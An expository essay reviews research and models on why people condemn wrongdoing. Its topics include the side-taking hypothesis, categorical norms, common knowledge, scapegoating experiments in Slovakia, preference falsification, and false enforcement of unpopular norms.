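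*Do humans really punish altruistically?* reports the laboratory finding that is most awkward for the idea that condemnation stabilizes cooperation. The study removed features of earlier experiments that might have artificially led witnesses to punish unfairness. Victims then punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not. The witnesses mainly felt envy of the unfair player's gains and showed little sign of moral anger. If this holds generally, a wronged person cannot count on strangers to sacrifice much on their behalf.

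Bystanders who don't punish an offender may still gossip. Catherine Molho and colleagues (2020) followed 257 people through their daily lives and collected about 1,500 reports of norm violations. People were more likely to confront an offender when they were the victim or had more power, and more likely to gossip when they had less power or the offence was severe. Gossip puts little burden on each speaker and lets people find out who agrees with them before anybody confronts the offender. That resembles the signalling stage in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model much more than a student in Zurich paying tokens to fine a stranger.

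## How bystanders agree on whom to condemn

People can learn from gossip whom their neighbours are ready to condemn, but gossip doesn't explain how the neighbours settle on the same person. Bystanders often face this choice. *Mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) cites American crime statistics from 1993 to 1999 showing that third parties were present at 72% of assaults, and that roughly half became involved.

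### Three ways to choose a side

In *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013), the same two psychologists proposed the side-taking hypothesis, which holds that condemnation guides bystanders to the same side as other bystanders. It starts from the fact that bystanders who back different people end up fighting each other. Suppose ten bystanders have to take sides, and each loses 1 point for every bystander on the other side.

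| How the ten divide | Loss to each on the larger side | Loss to each on the smaller side | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 7 and 3 | 3 | 7 | 42 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | none there | 0 |

The figures are invented, but they show why the bystanders are in a coordination game. Each bystander is safest on the larger side, whichever disputant that side supports. The table omits what happens to the disputant the group turns against, because the bystanders don't need to consider it when choosing a side.

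Bystanders can end up on the same side of a dispute by backing whoever has the higher status. Everyone can see who that is, so the bystanders rarely fight among themselves. But a high-status person who can count on support in every quarrel soon learns to take what he likes from the people below him, which threatens everyone except those at the top.

Another way for bystanders to choose sides is to back their friends. Weak people can then combine against a bully, but bystanders have different friends, so the group tends to split into evenly matched sides. DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, likens this to an arms race, in which everybody forms alliances to protect themselves from everybody else's. He cites ethnographic reports of squabbles that grew into brawls among hundreds of people, and of murders that set off cycles of revenge.

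Bystanders can also side against whichever disputant acted worse. If most of them share moral rules, they end up on the same side, as they would by backing the higher-ranking disputant. But the person who lied or stole today may be the wronged party tomorrow, so nobody can rely on the group's support in advance. DeScioli and Kurzban call this dynamic coordination. It avoids most of the fighting that comes with alliances and most of the exploitation that comes with hierarchy.

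A bystander may still side with a friend whom most others oppose. Suppose that a bystander who sides against a friend loses 3 more points. If five of the other nine bystanders oppose the friend, the bystander loses 5 points by staying loyal and 7 by deserting (4 for the bystanders who support the friend and 3 for the friendship), and so stays loyal. If seven oppose the friend, the bystander loses 7 points by staying loyal and only 5 by deserting, and so deserts. In *Morality*, an essay for the Center for Humans and Nature, DeScioli writes that people turn against friends and relatives accused of wrongdoing once the trouble of standing by them outweighs the benefit.

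The hypothesis also explains why people argue so much about moral rules in the abstract. A rule decides in advance who will win a certain kind of dispute, so each person wants rules that favour them. But everyone also needs the group to agree on a rule, and which one they agree on matters much less. In a quarrel over food, a rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share could put opposite sides in the wrong, yet either would keep the bystanders on the same side. The process doesn't favour rules that make people better off, so a group can coordinate on a destructive rule just as well. Judging acts is also only one of several equilibria. If everyone else backs the boss, a person who judges acts instead ends up on the losing side.

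### Cooperation or alliances instead?

Most evolutionary accounts treat morality as a means of cooperation. Nicolas Baumard and colleagues argued in 2013 that a sense of fairness evolved because people can choose their partners, so anyone who took more than their share lost the chance to work with others. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, proposed a broader theory, using game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They predicted that every culture would regard all seven as good, and checked this against the ethnographic records of 60 societies. The moral judgments they found of these behaviours were uniformly favourable. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and equally often in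 every region.

This is good evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation. It is much weaker evidence about what condemnation is for, because the researchers looked for seven cooperative behaviours and not for harmless ones that people condemn. DeScioli's examples of such harmless behaviours are same-sex marriage, birth control, lending at interest and scientific inquiry. Both findings can be true, because even if side-taking leaves the content of the rules open, people may still mostly argue for rules that help them cooperate.

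The two theories also classify some behaviour differently. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, and cite a survey in which vengeance by a kin group was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38. DeScioli treats the duty to avenge an ally as one of the burdens that judging acts helps people escape. Loyalty also poses a problem for his theory, because if a culture makes it a moral rule, judging the act will sometimes mean backing one's friends, and the group will still split.

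The evidence that best separates the theories comes from acts that do good but still seem wrong. In one study that DeScioli and Kurzban cite, 90% of people thought it impermissible to kill one person to save five others. In another, researchers described a market in body organs with provisions to meet every objection about people's welfare, and roughly half the participants still condemned it. If condemnation were a mechanism for promoting cooperation, it should depend more on an act's results.

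Defenders of the cooperation view have replied that these judgments are mistakes, produced by a rule of thumb such as "don't harm people" that usually works well. Kurzban, DeScioli and a colleague tested this reply in 2012. If the reluctance to kill came from a rule of thumb for looking after others, it should be strongest for a close relative. But participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. This result counts against that particular rule of thumb, but Baumard's theory allows a better reply, that few people would choose a partner who was prepared to kill them whenever that would save more lives. What people say about killing brothers in imagined scenarios is also weak evidence about why condemnation evolved.

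Another rival to the side-taking hypothesis, the moral-alliance account, explains bystanders' involvement by what they gain from it. A robbery victim wants help against the thief, and the thief may soon want help against the victim's friends. A bystander who helps either of them when they need it most may gain a lasting ally. On this account, people watch for wrongdoing because it shows them who needs support and which of their friends have become too much trouble to keep.

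Supporters of this account have two good objections to the side-taking hypothesis. First, many offences happen in private, so what somebody did is a poor signal for a crowd to coordinate on. A public coin toss or trial by ordeal would work better because everyone could see the result, but people mostly argue about the act. Second, a bystander who stays out of a fight avoids its dangers altogether, and most animals do stay out. DeScioli's partial answer to the second objection is that when both disputants ask the same person for support, that person will damage at least one relationship whatever they decide.

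The newest test is *Standing on principle* (2026), a set of seven experiments in which participants judged someone for siding against a friend in the friend's conflict with an acquaintance. Participants excused the disloyalty if the friend had violated the side-taker's own moral principles, but not if the side-taker had another motive, selfish or altruistic, or was relying on other people's moral judgments. The researchers take this as support for the side-taking hypothesis, on the grounds that it shows morality gives people a licence to abandon their allies. The result also fits the moral-alliance account fairly well, because a friend with known principles is more predictable than one who follows the crowd. If condemnation exists to keep bystanders together, it is a little odd that participants did not accept agreement with other people's moral judgments as an excuse.

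Both accounts have trouble explaining anonymous punishment. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) point out that third parties in laboratory games will often spend real money to anonymously punish bad behaviour towards others, even with no ally to win or crowd to join. Either side can reply that human psychology took shape in small groups where anonymity was rare. However, there may be less to explain, since witnesses in the earlier experiments stopped punishing once researchers had removed artificial features of the game.

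### Why norms use categories

The difficulty of observing acts would be less of a problem if bystanders with imperfect information still tended to reach the same conclusion. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) models when they can. The model addresses why many norms depend on a category even though the underlying concern is a matter of degree. For example, governments punish the use of chemical weapons, but not the killing of more than a certain number of civilians. Such categorical norms can rule out the less harmful choice. Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that chemical weapons would be more effective or humane than conventional ones at Iwo Jima.

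In the model, two governments learn separately about a possible atrocity, and each decides without consulting the other whether to impose sanctions. Neither wants to act alone. The table shows one government's payoffs, using numbers from the paper.

| | The other sanctions | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanction** | 4 | 0 |
| **Do not sanction** | 2 | 4 |

If a government thinks the other will impose sanctions with probability *r*, imposing sanctions itself yields 4*r* on average, and holding back yields 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*), or 4 − 2*r*. Imposing sanctions is better only when *r* is above 2/3.

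Suppose the norm is to punish any regime that kills more than 1,000 of its civilians. Each government has its own estimate of the toll, which can be wrong by up to 100 in either direction. The death tolls are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every toll over a wide range is equally likely. A government whose estimate is exactly 1,000 considers the other's equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees a one-half chance that the other will act too. Acting would yield 2 on average and holding back would yield 3, so it holds back.

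If the other government acts at 1,000, the chance that it will act reaches 2/3, which is enough for the first government to act too, when the first government's own estimate is about 1,037. But the other government can do the same calculation, so it will also wait for 1,037. That raises the safe estimate to about 1,073, and then to about 1,110. After 28 rounds the threshold has passed 2,000, and nothing stops it from rising further. Hoffman and colleagues ran computer simulations in which successful strategies spread, and thresholds gradually rose in the same way until nobody punished anything. When acting alone was less dangerous, so that a government needed less than a 50% chance that the other would join it, thresholds gradually fell until everybody punished everything.

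A norm against chemical weapons doesn't unravel like this. Suppose a regime uses them in 20% of cases, and two governments each test for residue with a test that is wrong 5% of the time. A government that finds residue puts the chance that the other found it too at 79%, which is above the 2/3 it needs to act, so it acts. A government that finds none puts that chance at only 6%, so it holds back. Each does best to follow its own test as long as the other does, and no borderline result would leave a government at fifty-fifty on what the other found.

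The governments can't make the numerical norm work by agreeing to treat "more than 1,000" as a category. A government with an estimate of 1,003 would still know it was close to the line and doubt that the other would act.

A threshold can hold if witnesses observe without error, commit in advance to acting, or don't need others to join them. For example, a trader can refuse to deal with anyone who cheats above a certain amount, whatever other traders do. A threshold can also hold if the amount takes only a few possible values. With ten values and an error of one step, there is a stable norm for any required confidence between 33% and 67%, but with twenty values and an error of two steps, the range shrinks to 40% to 60%. These conditions may explain why numerical limits are common in law and rare in gossip, since a court commits itself to a speed limit and accepts one official reading.

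The model also explains why people would judge acts rather than consequences, which the side-taking hypothesis had not explained. Two witnesses will usually agree on whether one man pushed another, but much less often on how much harm he did overall. People who want to punish only when others join them would therefore do better with rules about acts like pushing than with rules about overall harm.

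Categories help sustain harmful norms in the same way. In the American South under Jim Crow, black passengers had to give up their seats to white ones. The norm depended on racial category, not on whose skin was darker, and the "one drop" rule, under which any African ancestry made a person black, turned a matter of degree into two groups. Everyone therefore knew whose side the other passengers would take.

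These results all come from mathematics and simulation. They show that people who punish jointly, each relying on private information, will find thresholds hard to sustain. But existing norms may use categories for simpler reasons, for example because categories are easier to remember and teach.

### Public accusations

A bystander who has seen an act and is sure it was an offence may still not know whether the others have seen it. Common knowledge removes this doubt. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested its effect with a stag hunt. Participants chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. Some heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker, some got them from a messenger who told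 both partners, and some learned them separately. More people chose to work together after hearing the loudspeaker than after learning the payoffs in either of the other ways.

This doesn't show that people were thinking about who knows what, since a loudspeaker might simply make them feel like joining in. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked participants directly what characters in stories knew. In one story, Edward and his neighbour Sally both see a car crash. Participants were 87.7% confident, on average, that the characters knew about the event. They were nearly as confident about nested beliefs of the form "Sally knows that Edward knows that Sally knows", at 76.2% for two levels of nesting, 74.1% for four and 72.5% for six. Hardly anyone can keep six levels in mind, so participants were evidently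 inferring them from the events being public.

The participants also made mistakes. De Freitas and colleagues asked whether it would be reasonable to attribute nested beliefs of any depth to the characters. When both had witnessed the event together, 63.3% of participants agreed, but so did 23.3% when one character had secretly found out what the other knew. A second study used videos, such as one of two security guards who see a coffee spill. The figures were 89.5% when the guards could see each other and 17.5% when each was hidden from the other, although nobody should have agreed in the hidden case. Some people will therefore think that knowledge is shared when each member of a group has it only separately. Someone who makes that mistake about an offence may accuse the offender in public and find that nobody else is ready to act.

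None of these stories involved wrongdoing, but *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (Konishi, Oe and colleagues, 2017) studied how beliefs about other people affect condemnation. The researchers gave 237 Japanese students short descriptions of 30 offences, such as downloading music illegally or wearing everyday clothes to a wedding, and asked what proportion of Japanese people would condemn each one. Offences that students expected more people to condemn provoked more outrage (a correlation of 0.78) and less empathy for the offender (−0.74). Worse offences may simply attract both more outrage and more expected condemnation. But the link with outrage also held for most individual students after the researchers allowed for how the group saw each offence. Students who overestimated how many others would condemn an act tended to be angrier about it.

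To test whether expecting others to condemn an act causes outrage, the researchers presented another 102 students with six offences and told them either that the vast majority of earlier participants had thought the act "extremely bad" or that most had thought it "not terribly bad". The experimenter explicitly told them not to conform. Even so, students who heard that others condemned the act were more outraged and more willing to fine the offender. These effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation, and the information had no clear effect on disgust, empathy, or whether students would tell the offender about a dropped wallet. In a survey of 687 Japanese adults about offences they had witnessed, the correlation between outrage and expected condemnation was 0.27.

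Konishi and colleagues think that outrage solves the problem of second-order free riding, which knowledge alone would make worse. If I know that everyone else is about to punish a cheat, I can calculate that they don't need me, but if that knowledge makes me angry, I join in without calculating. The side-taking hypothesis also predicts that bystanders will follow one another. A more mundane explanation, though, is that students treated the majority's opinion as evidence of how bad the act was.

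### The lifeboat

If people become more willing to condemn someone because they expect others to, the process can work just as well against an innocent person. A thought experiment about a lifeboat shows that a single suggestion can be enough. Ten castaways have no food and agree to draw lots to decide whom to eat, so each has a one-in-ten chance of dying. Before they draw, Albert shouts that they should all eat Bob. This is better for the other nine, whose risk drops to zero, and they can easily overpower him.

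When they need another victim, everybody has learned the trick. Nine people shout nine different names, no majority forms, and they have to draw lots. None of them wants to let someone else choose, because that would raise their own risk from one in nine to one in eight. They put off the draw until the next morning, when eight of the nine shout for Charlotte, the only blonde on board. Nobody has anything against blondes, but "everyone except the blonde" is the majority that comes to mind most easily, and each of the eight can immediately check that they belong to it.

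After Charlotte's death, no difference among the survivors stands out enough for them to agree on whom to eat. Each suggests a difference that leaves the proposer in the majority, so one wants to eat the Canadian, another the Episcopalian and another the only person who doesn't work in retail.

The same number of people die whether the castaways draw lots or pick a target, so before anyone knows which trait will count, abandoning the lots gains them nothing on average and only moves the risk onto whoever is conspicuous. Once someone stands out, everyone else has a reason to prefer that target to the lots, and a castaway who spoke up for Charlotte would become conspicuous too. This makes Charlotte an evil Schelling point of the kind that harms a targeted few.

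The story depends on the harsh assumptions that any majority can get its way, that the castaways will answer to no authority afterwards, and that none of them minds committing murder. Real people often do mind, and they might also settle on drawing lots because its fairness makes it stand out too.

### Majorities and blame

Nobody in the lifeboat pretends that Charlotte deserves it, but elsewhere a majority usually says that its target has done something wrong. In *Blame games*, the essayist Benjamin Ross Hoffman tries to explain where the accusation comes from. He starts with a game in which players vote each other off an island one at a time and can take what the loser had. The first player to reveal anything distinctive becomes the obvious target, so the safest course is to agree loudly with the consensus, in terms too vague to have consequences for anyone in particular.

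Most groups also have an honest reason to single people out. If a bridge collapses, someone needs to find out whose mistake caused it so that the group can correct or replace that person. Benjamin Hoffman argues that anybody willing to lie can take over this process, because members who sincerely care about wrongdoing will join in against anyone they believe is guilty. He illustrates this with the biblical story of Naboth, who refuses to sell his vineyard to King Ahab. Queen Jezebel arranges for two false witnesses to accuse Naboth of blasphemy. The townspeople stone him to death, and Ahab takes the vineyard.

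Lying can backfire if the group finds out. A safer method, on this account, is to have so many rules that nearly everyone has broken one. The majority can then prosecute whomever it chooses on a true charge. In the last stage, people stop caring what the rules mean, and even reporting a crime can make someone a target. His example is Frank Serpico, the New York policeman who exposed corruption among his colleagues.

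According to the side-taking hypothesis, judging acts protects people from exploitation because the group's support depends on what somebody did and not on who they are. That works only if accusations are mostly true and people bring them evenly. If accusers can lie, or if everybody is guilty of something and accusers can choose whom to accuse, condemnation again depends on the accused's status, friends and conspicuousness. Bystanders may not notice, since each is sincerely judging an act.

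The essay offers stories but no data. One reader objected that the idea of a majority taking from a minority does not fit the case of Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence files, because the authorities gained no resources by going after him. Benjamin Hoffman answered that silencing people who speak about victims makes it easier to take resources later. That may be so, but the answer is so flexible that it is hard to think of a punishment that would count against the theory.

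### An experiment with scapegoats

People may also punish an innocent person when they have nothing to gain. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues tested this in *Shifting Punishment on Minorities* (2023). They worked in eastern Slovakia, where the Roma make up around 15% of the population and most live apart from the majority. The main participants were 337 students from the Slovak majority, aged 18 to 23.

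Each student learned about three strangers who had each earned €8 for some work. One of them, the wrongdoer, could have destroyed some or all of the earnings of another, the victim, without gaining anything. The third, the scapegoat, had played no part. The student had €9 and could pay to reduce the scapegoat's earnings, at 10 cents per euro. The student made this decision for each amount the wrongdoer might have destroyed (€0, €2, €4, €6 or €8). The victim always belonged to the student's own ethnic group. The researchers randomly chose whether the wrongdoer and the scapegoat were Slovak or Roma, and showed this with sets of twenty photographs, so the student knew each person's ethnicity but not their identity.

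When the wrongdoer had destroyed nothing, students took almost nothing from the scapegoat, whether Slovak or Roma. Some students did take money from the scapegoat after the wrongdoer had done harm, and 23% of all students punished a scapegoat at some point. The table shows how punishment changed with each additional euro the wrongdoer destroyed.

| | Slovak scapegoat | Roma scapegoat |
|---|---|---|
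| Extra amount taken, averaged over all students | €0.08 | €0.16 |
| Rise in the share of students who took anything | 1.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Extra amount taken, among students who took something | €0.20 | €0.39 |

On these figures, a wrongdoer who destroyed all €8 would lead the average student to take about €0.64 from an innocent Slovak and €1.28 from an innocent Roma. When students in a separate task could punish the wrongdoer instead, they took an average of €5.23 for the same offence, so most of them clearly knew who was to blame.

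The design rules out several explanations for the difference. The instructions made clear who had caused the harm, so students could not have suspected the scapegoat. They also had no reason to fear revenge from strangers who lived elsewhere. If they were always more hostile towards the Roma, they would also have punished them more harshly when nobody had done any harm, but they did not. Students were not holding the Roma collectively responsible for one Roma wrongdoer either, because they punished Roma scapegoats more harshly even when the wrongdoer was Slovak.

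Bauer and colleagues could not tell which of the remaining explanations is right. Seeing an injustice may make people angry enough to act on a hostility they usually control, or it may make their own bad behaviour seem more acceptable. Students may also have resented a Roma worker ending up with more money than the Slovak victim. The study also couldn't separate the effect of ethnicity from that of poverty, since the students knew that Roma people tend to be poorer.

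The researchers ran the same game with 484 young Roma adults. They punished scapegoats too, but no more harshly when the scapegoat was Slovak. This fits the old idea that people shift blame onto weaker groups. However, the difference between the two samples fell just short of statistical significance, and many Roma participants had more trouble with the instructions. All the experimenters belonged to the Slovak majority, which may have affected how either group behaved. Punishment was also unusually cheap and the offence unusually nasty, so people may punish scapegoats less in other settings.

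The experiment's main limitation as evidence of how crowds agree is that each student decided alone and in private, and gained nothing by choosing the same target as anyone else. It therefore measured a bias that people might bring to a group. The bias could matter more in a group, because members who did not share it might still expect the others to. They would then have the same reason to turn on the minority as the castaways had to turn on Charlotte. Bauer and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

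## Why people publicly enforce norms they privately reject

People who condemn someone because they expect everyone else to do so may not believe the accusation, and may even dislike the rule that the target broke. Obeying a disliked rule makes sense if they would be punished for breaking it, but it is harder to explain why they punish others for breaking it, because each punishment helps keep the rule in force. Metanorms partly explain this, since a group that punishes leniency can get its members to enforce almost anything, but people also condemn others when no rule requires them to.

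### Preference falsification

Preference falsification means stating in public a view one does not hold, because of social pressure. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. When choosing what to say in public, the person weighs reputation against integrity:

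V(*y*) = R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the private preference and *y* the public one. R is the reputational benefit of being known to hold *y*, which grows with the number of people who publicly side with *y*. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when *y* equals *x* and shrinks as the difference between them grows. The formula has no term for what the government or group ends up doing, because one person's statement rarely changes that. Someone can therefore know what they want and still publicly praise a government they would vote out in a secret ballot.

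Suppose everyone in a group privately rejects a norm. Lying about this makes a person worse off by 2 units, through discomfort. Being honest makes them worse off by 5 units times the share of the others who condemn their honesty.

| Share of others who condemn honesty | Loss from honesty | Loss from lying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 3 | 2 |
| All | 5 | 2 |

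Honesty is the better choice only when the share of others who condemn it is below 0.4. If everyone is honest and nobody condemns honesty, nobody gains by lying. If everyone lies and condemns honesty, a person who alone spoke honestly would lose 5 instead of 2. Both outcomes are stable, although everyone is worse off by 2 in the second. The game resembles a stag hunt, and lying is the safer choice even though it leads to the worse outcome. A newcomer who guessed that half of the others would condemn honesty would expect to lose 2.5 by being honest and 2 by lying, and so would lie.

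If lying about one's views caused no discomfort, a single critic would be enough to silence everyone. Kuran uses this discomfort to explain why some supporters of the Shah of Iran stood by him at great personal risk even after his fall in 1979, when others had changed sides. Those who favoured him most would have found it hardest to pretend to oppose him.

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran added a third consideration, what the person would like to happen. *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen 1996) illustrates this with a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who wants 30 but lives in a society that rewards people for saying 70 will probably declare something in between. Preference falsification can therefore be partial, and a moderate public statement may conceal a fairly strong private view.

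If many people publicly support what they privately reject, nobody can easily tell what the population thinks. Kuran notes that in September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would probably survive. Their surprise doesn't prove that people had been hiding their views, since opinions might have changed quickly. In Kuran's full model, people differ in how much they dislike the government, so a small event can set off a cascade of defections, which is one way a harmful norm can collapse.

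### Why silence is not enough

The example above assumed that people who lie also condemn. If they lied but didn't condemn anyone, the share of condemners would be zero and anyone could be honest without being condemned. In Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Emperor's New Clothes", the crowd pretends to admire clothes that don't exist until a child laughs. A norm that rests only on an exaggerated fear of punishment should be about as fragile as that pretence.

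In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) tried to explain why some norms survive even after someone openly challenges them, as the child does in "The Emperor's New Clothes". They proposed that people punish others to look sincere. Those who really believe in a norm often want others to obey it out of conviction, because someone who obeys only for approval will stop when nobody is watching. Institutions have sometimes made this demand explicit. As of 2009, University of California employees had to swear to defend the constitution "without any mental reservation", and the Spanish Inquisition required people who had confessed after torture to affirm that their confession was true and freely given.

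People who conform for approval therefore worry about exposure, and they tend to worry too much. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well others can read their inner states, and liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Condemning an offender is an easy way to look like a believer. Centola and colleagues use the term "false enforcement" for punishing others who break a norm that the punisher privately rejects. In a witch trial, the accused could best prove that a confession was sincere by naming other witches, which produced more defendants with the same problem.

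Adding suspicion to the worked example shows that it is needed to keep people condemning others. Suppose that a person who condemns others loses an extra 1, and that a person who conforms silently loses 3 times the share of others who condemn, because the condemners suspect silent people. When everyone else condemns, an honest person loses 5. A silent conformist also loses 5 (2 for lying and 3 from suspicion), but someone who conforms and condemns loses only 3 (2 for lying and 1 for condemning). Without suspicion, a silent conformist would lose only 2, so people would stop condemning and honesty would become safe.

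As more people comply with a norm, those who believe in it have less reason to enforce it because there are fewer violations to correct. But those who falsely enforce it to look sincere have more reason to do so.

### The Emperor's Dilemma

Centola and colleagues built a computer simulation to test whether a few believers could start this process among people who nearly all reject the norm. It had 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Believers always followed the norm. Each disbeliever had a level of conviction, drawn at random between 0 and 0.38, and complied when the share of neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing the opposite, was larger than that level. Disbelievers began to enforce the norm themselves when that difference exceeded their conviction by 0.125, which is one neighbour in eight.

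| Extra neighbours enforcing the norm | Share of disbelievers who falsely enforce it |
|---|---|
| 2 | about one-third |
| 3 | about two-thirds |
| 4 | just under 99% |

At the start, every agent acted on its private belief and none enforced the norm. When all the agents could see one another, believers had to make up about a third of the population to spread the norm. A handful had no effect because they were a tiny share of the agents each disbeliever saw. When agents could see only their neighbours, five believers scattered at random among 995 disbelievers also failed, but the norm usually took over if the believers were next to each other.

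In a model where each person has eight neighbours, a cluster of three believers can spread a norm that the people around them privately reject. The believers start enforcing the norm because their neighbours ignore it. A disbeliever who borders all three feels pressure from three of eight neighbours, or 0.375, and will enforce the norm despite privately rejecting it if their conviction is below 0.25. Once a couple of disbelievers do this, people further out also have three enforcing neighbours, and the norm spreads from one overlapping neighbourhood to the next. The believers can stop enforcing it when everybody nearby complies. Adding an equal number of disbelievers who never gave in did not stop the norm from taking over.

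Larger numbers of scattered believers could be less effective at spreading false enforcement than a small cluster, because believers who are surrounded by compliance stop enforcing, and pockets of dissent then survive. False enforcement also spread less when the researchers replaced more than about 1% of local ties on the grid with random ties to distant parts of it, and above 10% it did not spread at all. Random ties reduce the overlap between neighbourhoods, so a person on the edge of the affected area may have one enforcing neighbour instead of three. Centola and colleagues describe the spread of false enforcement as a sampling problem, in which people mistake a local cluster for general opinion.

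In one version of the model, the norm collapsed because agents who had falsely enforced it for long enough came to believe in it. These converts no longer had anything to hide, and they believed too weakly to enforce the norm out of conviction, so the pressure on everyone else fell. In the run that the paper reports, two-thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply. This result depends on the assumption that converts believe only weakly. If some came to believe strongly, the norm would presumably last longer.

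The simulation shows what would happen if people behaved like the agents, and Centola and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence that clearly favoured their mechanism over others. The agents enforce because they follow a rule that makes them do so under enough pressure, not because they want to look sincere. James Kitts's 2003 field study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives also goes against the sampling explanation. Members overestimated support for the dietary rules, which fits the theory, but they told their friends when they had broken the rules, and close local ties made their estimates more accurate.

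### Wine, philosophy and the lone dissenter

Outside a laboratory, it is usually impossible to tell whether someone who enforces a norm believes in it. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) opens with the 1978 mass suicide at Jonestown in Guyana, where more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died. One member, Christine Miller, publicly argued against it, and other members denounced her. Some of them may have had private doubts too, but nobody can now find out. So the researchers created norms in the laboratory that they had good reason to think participants would privately doubt.

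In the first experiment, 52 students sat at computers and tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All the wine came from one bottle, but the third cup also contained vinegar. Each student saw four other people's grades, gave their own, and then saw a fifth person's grades. The computer generated all five people.

| Cup | Contents | Grades from the first four | Grade from the last |
|---|---|---|---|
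| First | wine | A, A, B, A | A |
| Second | the same wine | D, C, D, D | A |
| Third | wine with vinegar | C, C, C, C | C |

Both cups held the same wine, so the majority was wrong to grade the second lower, and only the last person graded the two equally. Of the 51 students whose data were retained, 27 followed the majority in grading the second cup below the first, 13 graded them equally and 11 preferred the second. Since 11 students preferred the second cup even though the wines were identical, some of the 27 were probably also reporting an honest impression.

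The students then graded one another's ability as wine tasters. Half did this anonymously, and the others did it publicly and went first, so they had nobody to copy. Students who had gone along with the majority rated its members above the dissenter in public, but rated the dissenter higher in private. Students who had not gone along preferred the dissenter in both conditions. The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on only 27 conformists split between the two conditions.

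A pilot version with 18 students failed because they ignored the majority, which praised the wine tainted with vinegar. On average, the students graded the untainted wine at 3.83 and the tainted wine at 2.78. Willer and colleagues concluded that people may need some doubt about their own judgment before they will enforce a false norm, at least when the pressure is mild. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, participants who had to match the lengths of lines gave an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time after everyone else had done so. Conformity evidently does not always require doubt, but Asch did not ask his participants to punish anyone, so his experiments did not test enforcement.

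The second experiment replaced the wine with a passage of academic nonsense that the physicist Alan Sokal had written in 1996 to show that a journal would publish something unintelligible. The researchers attributed it to a prizewinning Harvard philosopher. Sixteen students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, between a C− and a D+. Another sixty graded it publicly after four simulated students had given it As and Bs, and their average was 2.73, about a B−. A final simulated student then gave it Cs and Ds.

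When these sixty students graded each other in private, the ones who had praised the passage rated the dissenter about the same as the majority. In public, they rated the majority higher and the dissenter lower. This is better evidence than the wine experiment because it involved more people and the private grades show directly what students thought of the passage when nobody was pressing them.

Enforcing a norm hides private disagreement only if it convinces others that the enforcer is sincere. In the third experiment, 45 students read the same passage and learned that someone had praised it in a group discussion. Half learned that this person had then rated a fellow admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. The rest learned that the person had rated both at 5. On average, the first group guessed that the person had privately rated the passage at 7.73, while the second group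 guessed 6.31. The first group also suspected the person less of pretending, averaging 3.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36 in the second group.

These students had not been pressured themselves, and people who have just faked an opinion may be quicker to suspect others of faking. Willer and colleagues think most people will still be fooled, because most enforcement of most norms is sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, draw an odd implication from this argument, that an enforcer looks more sincere than a bystander but is more likely to have broken the norm in private.

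Participants in these experiments lost nothing by marking a stranger down. If they had to give something up to do it, presumably fewer would, but those who did would be more convincing. An explicit duty to report offenders, as in a school's honour code, should make those who report less convincing, since reporting someone because the rules require it doesn't show what a person believes.

### Pluralistic ignorance

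False enforcement can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most people reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. The social psychologist Floyd Allport coined the term around 1931, and two later psychologists described the condition as "no one believes, but everyone thinks that everyone believes". It can also occur without enforcement, when people take each other's silence or compliance for agreement.

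The best-known modern evidence comes from research on drinking at American universities. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students were privately less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, summarise the research as showing that most students think their peers are uniformly more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves. Students who believe this are likely to see their own unease as unusual.

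Students also misjudge how much others drink. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* describes research covering more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges. The gap between how much students thought their peers drank and how much they actually drank was sometimes three drinks or more, and at some colleges over 70% of students overestimated. One researcher explained that students go by the few most visible drinkers. However, a student could be wrong about how much others drink but right about how much they approve of drinking.

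People can also underestimate how generous others in their group are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who are willing to give blood for free expect others to want payment. People who give to beggars or return a lost wallet often claim a selfish motive afterwards. Their explanations seem to follow a norm of self-interest that many of them don't live by, and each invented motive makes the norm look more widely accepted.

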